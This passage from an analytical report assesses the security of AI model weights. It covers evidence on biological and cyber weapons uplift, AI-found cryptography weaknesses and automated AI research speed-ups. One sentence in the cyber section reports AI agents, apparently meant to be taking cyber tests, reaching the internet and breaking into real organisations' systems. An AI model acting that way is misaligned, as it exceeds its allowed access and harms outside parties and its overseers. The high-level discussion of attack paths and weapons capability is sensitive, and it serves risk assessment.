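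People can do much less in advance to adapt to automated AI research. Software makers can fix a flaw and doctors can treat a disease, but no similar measure would restore the lead lost when a rival steals the model that does the research.

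## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons capability

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two kinds of help with weapons. CB-1 means helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 means replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The distinction matters for security because the two kinds attract different thieves. Researchers have run one large laboratory experiment on CB-1, with models that are now more than a year old. The evidence on CB-2 is more limited. Most of the public evidence on both concerns biology, so conclusions about chemical weapons are less certain.

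### A laboratory trial with novices

In early 2025, models began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). To find out whether models could also help untrained people at a laboratory bench, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

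Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five harmless tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

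Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. People with models also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

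Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and a lower chance of success, but it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these models and users.

The main result is much less informative. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core sequence. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

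The table compares the trial with two other results, both included in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026).

| Kind of test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written virology questions | Leading model against virologists in their own specialties | 43.8% correct against 22.1% |
| Eight sets of biology tasks on a computer | Novices with models against novices with the internet | 4.16 times as accurate |
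| A typical laboratory task | The same | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed |
| The core laboratory sequence | The same | 5.2% finished against 6.6% |

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly because the studies measure different things. But they conclude that models have so far helped much more with digital work than with physical work.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

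One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. If so, better models might not help novices much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on a review of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

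In one task, participants had to choose materials from a list, and a method of combining them, before they did any laboratory work. In the model group, 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21 percent and made a lack of practical skill seem to have stopped most of the others. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and the models had frequently given bad advice.

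Sixty people in the model group requested materials for this task. If all of them had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed it. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it suggests that correct advice alone could have made a large difference on this task.

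Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. Their participants had only four hours of training in using models and weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could spend months preparing.

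Karnofsky may have meant this trial when he mentioned a randomised trial in February 2026, though he did not name it. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

### Precaution and demonstrated uplift

Tests of Claude Opus 4 led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. After weapon-planning trials, questioning by experts and long virology tasks, the company could not rule out that the model could significantly help novices, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that a novice "might" succeed in making a dangerous virus.

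OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The laboratory trial comes closest to directly testing Anthropic's decision, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day. It did not demonstrate the uplift that Anthropic feared, but it could easily have missed a real effect, so the result doesn't make the precaution a mistake. Still, the activation of ASL-3 is evidence of Anthropic's uncertainty in May 2025, not proof that novices could make weapons with AI by then.

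Anthropic has since made firmer claims. In July 2026 it said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have them. There has been no newer laboratory trial, so this judgement presumably reflects better test results and expert opinion. It is a stronger claim than "we can't rule it out", but it still doesn't show that more novices succeed.

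Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a September 2026 *New York Times* analysis.

### Help for experts

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Most participants said they couldn't have completed the task in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

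The reports were weak, and none scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. It saved experts a great deal of time on reading and computation but did not provide a leading specialist's judgement.

Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company hasn't explained what score would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test it knew of for this threshold dated from May 2026. Tests that need teams of specialists are hard to repeat for every model, and outsiders can't easily check the results.

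Anthropic has also changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold, a change it calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. In June 2026, after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Under the earlier wording, it might have had to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

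The earlier wording is more useful for weight security, because a state that already employs weapons specialists could find a model worth stealing even if the model can't replace them. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less from AI than amateurs in relative terms, because states start from a higher level. But they add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with skilled staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

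There are signs that states want AI help with biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Some requests about pathogens appear to have come from foreign state laboratories, enikos.gr reports. A state that can't get answers from the online service has more reason to steal the model's weights.

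These findings also suggest that novices may not be the first to benefit, although this is usually assumed. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. The bad advice in the laboratory trial would probably have misled a trained biologist less often. A small group with one or two trained members might therefore gain from a model before a lone amateur does, and well before the model reaches CB-2.

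### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots, biological design tools are also relevant to weapons. Scientists use these AI systems, which learn patterns from data such as DNA or protein sequences and can propose new sequences. Researchers have used them to design working proteins and complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes produced viable viruses in the laboratory.

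Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and then shown that it worked. A pathogen would need many properties at once, such as the ability to reproduce in people and spread between them. The working bacteriophage designs were also fairly similar to known viruses. In chemistry, researchers took only hours to turn a drug-discovery model into one that proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known and new agents. Turning these candidates into a weapon would still take much more work, because someone would have to make and test the substances.

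Unlike leading chatbots, these tools can be built without a frontier company's budget. A relatively lightweight model can do useful design work if it is fine-tuned on detailed biological data, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, so universities can build their own, and many publish them. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

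Strict security at AI companies does nothing to contain a tool that is already public. Developers can leave data on dangerous viruses out of the training set, but this safeguard is limited. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers restored a modest amount of the relevant ability by fine-tuning the model on such viruses.

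The two kinds of system are starting to work together. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes general-purpose AI agents that can run some design tools on their own, so more people can use the tools and experts can try far more designs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the company's models designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 chosen targets in tests by outside laboratories. That was legitimate drug research, but if the main obstacle to misusing a public design tool is knowing how to operate it, a stolen chatbot could remove much of that obstacle. Securing the chatbot's weights would then still be useful, even though anyone can download the design tool.

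### Why a weak thief may be enough

Judging by the laboratory trial, weapons advice might take little computing. The trial's heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for its newest models. At that price, the user's tokens would cost $56 even if all of them were charged as output, and an agent that used a hundred times as many would cost $5,600. A thief would also need machines with enough memory to hold the model. Those would cost more, but an organised group could probably rent them for a short time.

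The person who misuses the model also doesn't have to be the one who steals it. A criminal could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could copy them for a group they sympathise with. A state might intend to keep a stolen model secret but lose it through its own poor security. Once someone posts the weights online, people with no hacking skill can download them.

Models at the novice threshold need SL3 security that works reliably, including against insiders. This is more urgent than the lack of SL4, because Anthropic's current protections don't cover theft by sophisticated insiders and both leading companies may still be slightly below SL3. Strict security matters more for models that help experts, because states are the most likely to steal them.

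A weak attacker may not need to steal model weights. Boko Haram militants have used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including designing explosive devices, according to University of Cambridge research covered in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Steven Adler, who formerly led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, warned in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that a freely downloadable model would soon match Claude Opus 4's ability to help with weapons.

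If open-weight models trail closed models by less than a year in biology, they had probably matched Claude Opus 4 by mid-2026, so stealing its weights would now gain an attacker little. Stealing a 2026 model could still matter, because its advice is more accurate than Opus 4's, until open-weight models match that accuracy.

### Laboratory skill and materials

An attacker with a good model still has to do the physical work. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that this is a weaker obstacle than people assume. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, and how to follow a procedure reliably in weeks or months. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, but the paper suggests that the simplest forms of misuse may not require it.

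The laboratory trial supports them in part. More than half of the participants without models managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even with a free, fully equipped laboratory. Some failed because of bad planning, which better models could fix. The others would have needed more practice, time or help from someone with experience.

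Machines may eventually do more of the hands-on laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. An attacker would need access to such a robot, and assembling DNA is one well-defined step in a much longer process.

The other obstacle is getting the materials, which the trial supplied. Adler concedes that this may be a bigger bottleneck than people have believed. Governments can also restrict access to materials without AI companies' cooperation. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in autumn 2026, and biosecurity experts cautiously praised them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Such checks may become less reliable as AI helps people design dangerous sequences that don't resemble known ones.

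These obstacles reduce the expected damage from a theft, and so how much a company should spend to prevent one. They protect least against groups that already have skilled members. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists when it released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo's trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A similar group today could do the laboratory work itself and use a model for planning and troubleshooting.

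## Evidence on cyber attack capability

Cyber attacks need no materials or laboratory skill, and testers can let a model carry one out on computers they own. However, most of the evidence comes from these practice systems, which are easier to attack than real ones.

### Longer tasks, shorter doubling times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress with a time horizon, defined here as the length of cyber task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Testers run a model on tasks that range from minutes to many hours of expert work, fit a curve to its success rate by task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 80 percent.

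A common curve for a model's chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is eight hours, the model succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 10 percent of 72-hour tasks. A company that wants a dependable assistant would look at the 80 percent figure, but an attacker who can try many targets with little effort may be content with 10 percent. AISI's horizon can therefore understate what a patient attacker could do with the same model.

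AISI first estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. The difference is large over the time it takes to build strict security. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one. In May 2026, AISI said that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends.

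Two models aren't enough to show whether the trend has become steeper or whether progress jumped once and will return to the old rate. The horizon also gets harder to measure as it grows, because long tasks are expensive to make and few people have the time to attempt them for comparison. But AISI has so far underestimated the pace. It revised its estimate upwards, and new models then exceeded the revised estimate.

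### A simulated attack on a whole network

In a real attack, an intruder typically has to get into one machine, find passwords there, use them to reach other machines and eventually take control of something valuable. AISI built a simulated network attack with 32 steps to test whether a model could do this alone. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a version of the model saved later in its development did so in 6 of 10.

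These results show that a model can complete the whole attack without a person guiding each step. They are much weaker evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37 percent of the time.

Small improvements in reliability also have a large effect on a long attack. If a model had a 90 percent chance of success at every step and got one try at each, it would finish all 32 steps only about 3 percent of the time. To finish 30 percent of the time, it would need about 96 percent reliability per step, and to finish 60 percent of the time, about 98 percent. These numbers are only a guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again. But this effect may be why a model can go from never completing an attack to completing it often within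 a few months.

The simulation has no active defenders to watch the network for suspicious behaviour, disconnect compromised machines or change stolen passwords, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers of a practice network also build in a route to the target.

The lack of defenders matters most when an attack fails. Without them, an attacker whose runs succeed 30 percent of the time can repeat the attack until it works. If half of all failed runs alerted defenders who then shut the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 46 percent. For an attacker whose runs succeed 60 percent of the time, it would be 75 percent. Good defenders would lower these chances further, since they could also interrupt runs that would otherwise have succeeded. AISI's results are therefore good evidence about small organisations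 that nobody is guarding closely, but poor evidence about an AI company with staff on watch day and night.

### OpenAI's ratings and the real intrusions

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. It gave its first Critical rating, to Astra, on 1 September. The seven months between the ratings are an unreliable measure of how fast the capability grew, because OpenAI gave the first when it could no longer rule out High capability and the second when it had evidence of Critical capability. If GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High, models went from High to Critical in less than seven months.

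After the Critical rating, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak. These restrictions don't apply to a thief who has the weights, so the gap between what a thief and a customer can get is wider for Astra than for a model OpenAI offers without such limits. This gives a foreign intelligence service that can't become a tester a stronger reason to steal the model.

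Agents have also succeeded outside simulations. During 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic that were supposed to be taking cyber tests reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face. However, none of these organisations had the defences that strict security requires.

### One stolen generation and the next

Cyber capability affects how hard a model is to steal as well as how much damage it could do once stolen, which is why Karnofsky worries that one stolen generation of models could help a state steal the next. Biological capability also affects the potential damage, but it has little effect on how hard the model is to steal.

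How serious this is depends on how much a stolen model helps with the next theft. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing each new generation with its own tools, and a 40 percent chance if it already holds the previous one. In the long run it would hold the newest generation 25 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 20 percent it would manage without that help. If holding the previous generation raised the chance to 80 percent, it would hold the newest one half the time, and one early success would often lead to a long series of thefts.

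A leading state already employs excellent hackers, so it probably gains less from a stolen model than a weaker state does. Karnofsky's tripwire for cyber operations accordingly concerns moderately resourced states. A model that crossed it would let more states attempt an SL4-class or even an SL5-class operation. RAND's levels describe operations partly by their staff and budget, which would become a worse guide to an attacker's strength if ten people with a good model could do the work of a hundred. A company could then rank lower on RAND's scale even if its defences were as strong as before.

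The stolen model also has to be better than what the state could get for free. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, so the state would have to use a stolen model before open-weight models catch up.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities, and an AI company is unusually well placed to do so. It has its newest model before anyone else, the source code of its own systems, plenty of computing power and the authority to change those systems. In an early example, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues.

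A company could gain a large defensive advantage from having a model one generation ahead of an attacker's. Suppose the company's systems contain 200 exploitable flaws and its newest model finds 95 percent of them. Once those are fixed, ten remain. A thief then searches the same systems with a stolen copy of the previous model, which would have found 70 percent of the original flaws. If the two models find flaws independently, the thief will find about seven of the remaining ten. If the older model finds only flaws that the newer one also finds, the thief will find none. Models from the same developer probably find many of the same flaws, so the actual number is likely to be somewhere in between, and the stolen model may be of limited use against the company that made it.

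However, the company has to deal with every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. It also depends on suppliers who may be slow to fix their products. When a supplier releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. A model can make this comparison much faster than a person.

Better software also doesn't protect against bribed staff, planted spies or tampered hardware, all of which are on RAND's list of attack vectors. If AI makes the software much harder to break into, states will presumably put more effort into these other routes. The argument that defenders gain as much as attackers is therefore strongest for remote attacks on systems that a company controls and can repair quickly, and it doesn't show that cyber capability makes weights safer overall.

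### The December 2026 warning about encryption

Most work on cyber capability concerns mistakes in software, but the encryption discoveries that US officials disclosed in December 2026 involve weaknesses in the underlying mathematics.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many systems rely on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to make a larger one. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could solve some of these problems, so the US standards institute NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods that use different mathematics.

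On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in ..." (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't identify the affected systems, but they expected such AI capabilities to spread, including to cybercriminals and US adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

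The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Its guidance lists older methods to find and remove, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't describe any of these methods as broken, and that none had been approved for national security systems. Operators who can't upgrade yet may temporarily use larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately.

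Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed their part in a joint statement. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and neither the companies nor the government saw an immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are, because the companies haven't published their methods. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement came two days later but doesn't contradict this, since a weakness can make a system easier to attack without making an attack practical. The best independent confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse,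 chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. He called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, as saying the NSA's warning was "not business as usual".

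A US official told reporters that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the research Anthropic had published two days earlier. Anthropic's research described a theoretical attack involving lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, but Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. Organisations that replace their encryption now may therefore have to replace some of it again.

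The discoveries soon made existing plans out of date. An executive order of June 2026 had given US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. When the NSA announced new measures on 1 October, it attributed the threat to quantum computers. Two months later it cited AI as well and asked for immediate action. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

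Lists of dangerous capabilities barely covered a model's ability to weaken a cipher, which is closer to research mathematics than to hacking. Karnofsky's cyber tripwires and OpenAI's thresholds concern hacking operations and software flaws, and a test such as AISI's network attack wouldn't detect this ability. The harm is also different, because a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses the method. The remedy is to replace the method everywhere, whereas a software maker can usually repair a flaw by updating one product.

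Spies who store encrypted data to read later threaten model weights less than diplomatic or military secrets, because weights lose their value faster. Suppose a company finishes replacing its old encryption in mid-2027 and a model's weights are worth stealing for a year. A thief who copied the last weights protected by the old encryption would have to break it by about mid-2028 to gain much. Forged digital signatures may be a greater danger to weights. They could let an attacker pass off malicious software as a genuine update from one of the company's suppliers, although nobody has reported that the new discoveries make this possible.

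Methods for exploiting weaknesses are worth stealing, and CBS News notes that hackers might take them from the AI companies. Like a training technique, a method could be short enough to pass on in conversation, so limits on outgoing data wouldn't protect it. Securing the weights would instead help stop a thief from running the stolen model to repeat the research. Both companies made their discoveries with unreleased models, so a thief could have obtained this ability before the public knew the models existed.

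*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports their argument, since other developers' models will probably reach the same level. But until organisations replace the old encryption, every new discovery gives a state another reason to break into companies whose security is at or just below SL3, according to the December assessments.

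## Evidence on automated AI research

The strictest thresholds concern how fast AI improves overall. This is harder to measure than hacking ability, which testers can check by running an exploit the model has written. Nobody can rerun a company's past year without AI to see how much slower its research would have been, so companies mostly publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how much code a model writes, how many research tasks it completes and how many projects it leads. A model could do well on all of these and still make AI progress only slightly faster.

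Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities". These can differ greatly. If researchers get twice as much done but spend the extra effort on minor experiments, the company's models won't improve twice as fast.

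OpenAI's Critical threshold is also partly based on the speed of progress, but it requires roughly five times the 2024 rate for several months. A company whose rate of progress doubled would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain far short of OpenAI's.

### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026. The company's engineers were each producing about eight times as many lines of code as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

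Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research by much less, because researchers also do other work. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the whole job would still be only twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

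Tests of code quality are more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Faster training code lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. But the code Anthropic uses for its largest training runs is presumably well optimised already, so a speedup close to 52 times is unlikely there. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures.

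### Completing research tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. So an unaided agent still fails at most of the longer tasks, and the "intern" depends heavily on human direction.

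Success also varies with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of them, the success rate will rise even if the models stay the same.

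In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents came to $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. This comparison is close to OpenAI's High threshold for AI research. The poll is small and measures preference, but it suggests that OpenAI's models are at or near that threshold.

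### Leading projects and having ideas

By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it, and their ratings might overstate Claude's role, but if they did so to the same degree in both months, the increase would still be real.

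The 26 percent figure may also leave out most of the key work. Outside evaluators from METR found in autumn 2026 that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects and still have little influence on the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

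OpenAI tried to trace those decisions by asking researchers where the main ideas behind two models came from. The people who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited humans with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae reports that researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for either model. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close checking, although one had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long.

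### The overall rate of progress

The best evidence on the overall rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It had access to test scores for unreleased models and measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and spending on agents.

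METR used an index that combines many test scores into one number for each Anthropic model. It found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

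80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes another reading of the scores, by the philosopher Toby Ord (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. For example, if the index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 28.5 in one year, the new rate would be 1.9 times the old one. If 7.5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying rise would be 21 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's own estimate is also 1.4.

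Forecasting AI Futures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, raises the similar possibility that later models will return to a slower pace. That hasn't happened yet. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures on training compute, is also confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration.

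Other doubts concern the tests. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against rival models than against its own earlier ones. METR says the company may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. The scores cover tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. A doubling on the index also depends on its scale, because a point near the top may not represent the same amount of progress as a point lower down.

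Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, partly because the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.3 times using Ord's figure.

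### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. It adds that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

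In September Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration, but that finding is now out of date. After METR's assessment came out, 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic had said in its latest IPO filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications, not what it would do. A claim of rapid progress might attract investors, but this one also makes Anthropic look unprepared, because its policy recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at this threshold and its own security is at or just below SL3.

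The claim is more plausible against the policy's older baseline. METR compared recent progress with 2024–25, whereas version 3.0 of the policy referred to 2018–2024. If progress was already faster in 2024–25 than in the earlier period, a company could have doubled the older rate without doubling the newer one. Even Ord's figure of 1.4 would be enough if the 2024–25 rate was about 1.4 times the older one, because 1.4 × 1.4 is nearly 2. But under the policy it also matters whether automation plausibly caused the acceleration, and AI would have contributed less to the early part of it.

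### Why outsiders depend on companies' figures

A company's best models and training records are inside the company, and judging the pace of progress from public models alone can be misleading. Mowshowitz says that without the unreleased models, one could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

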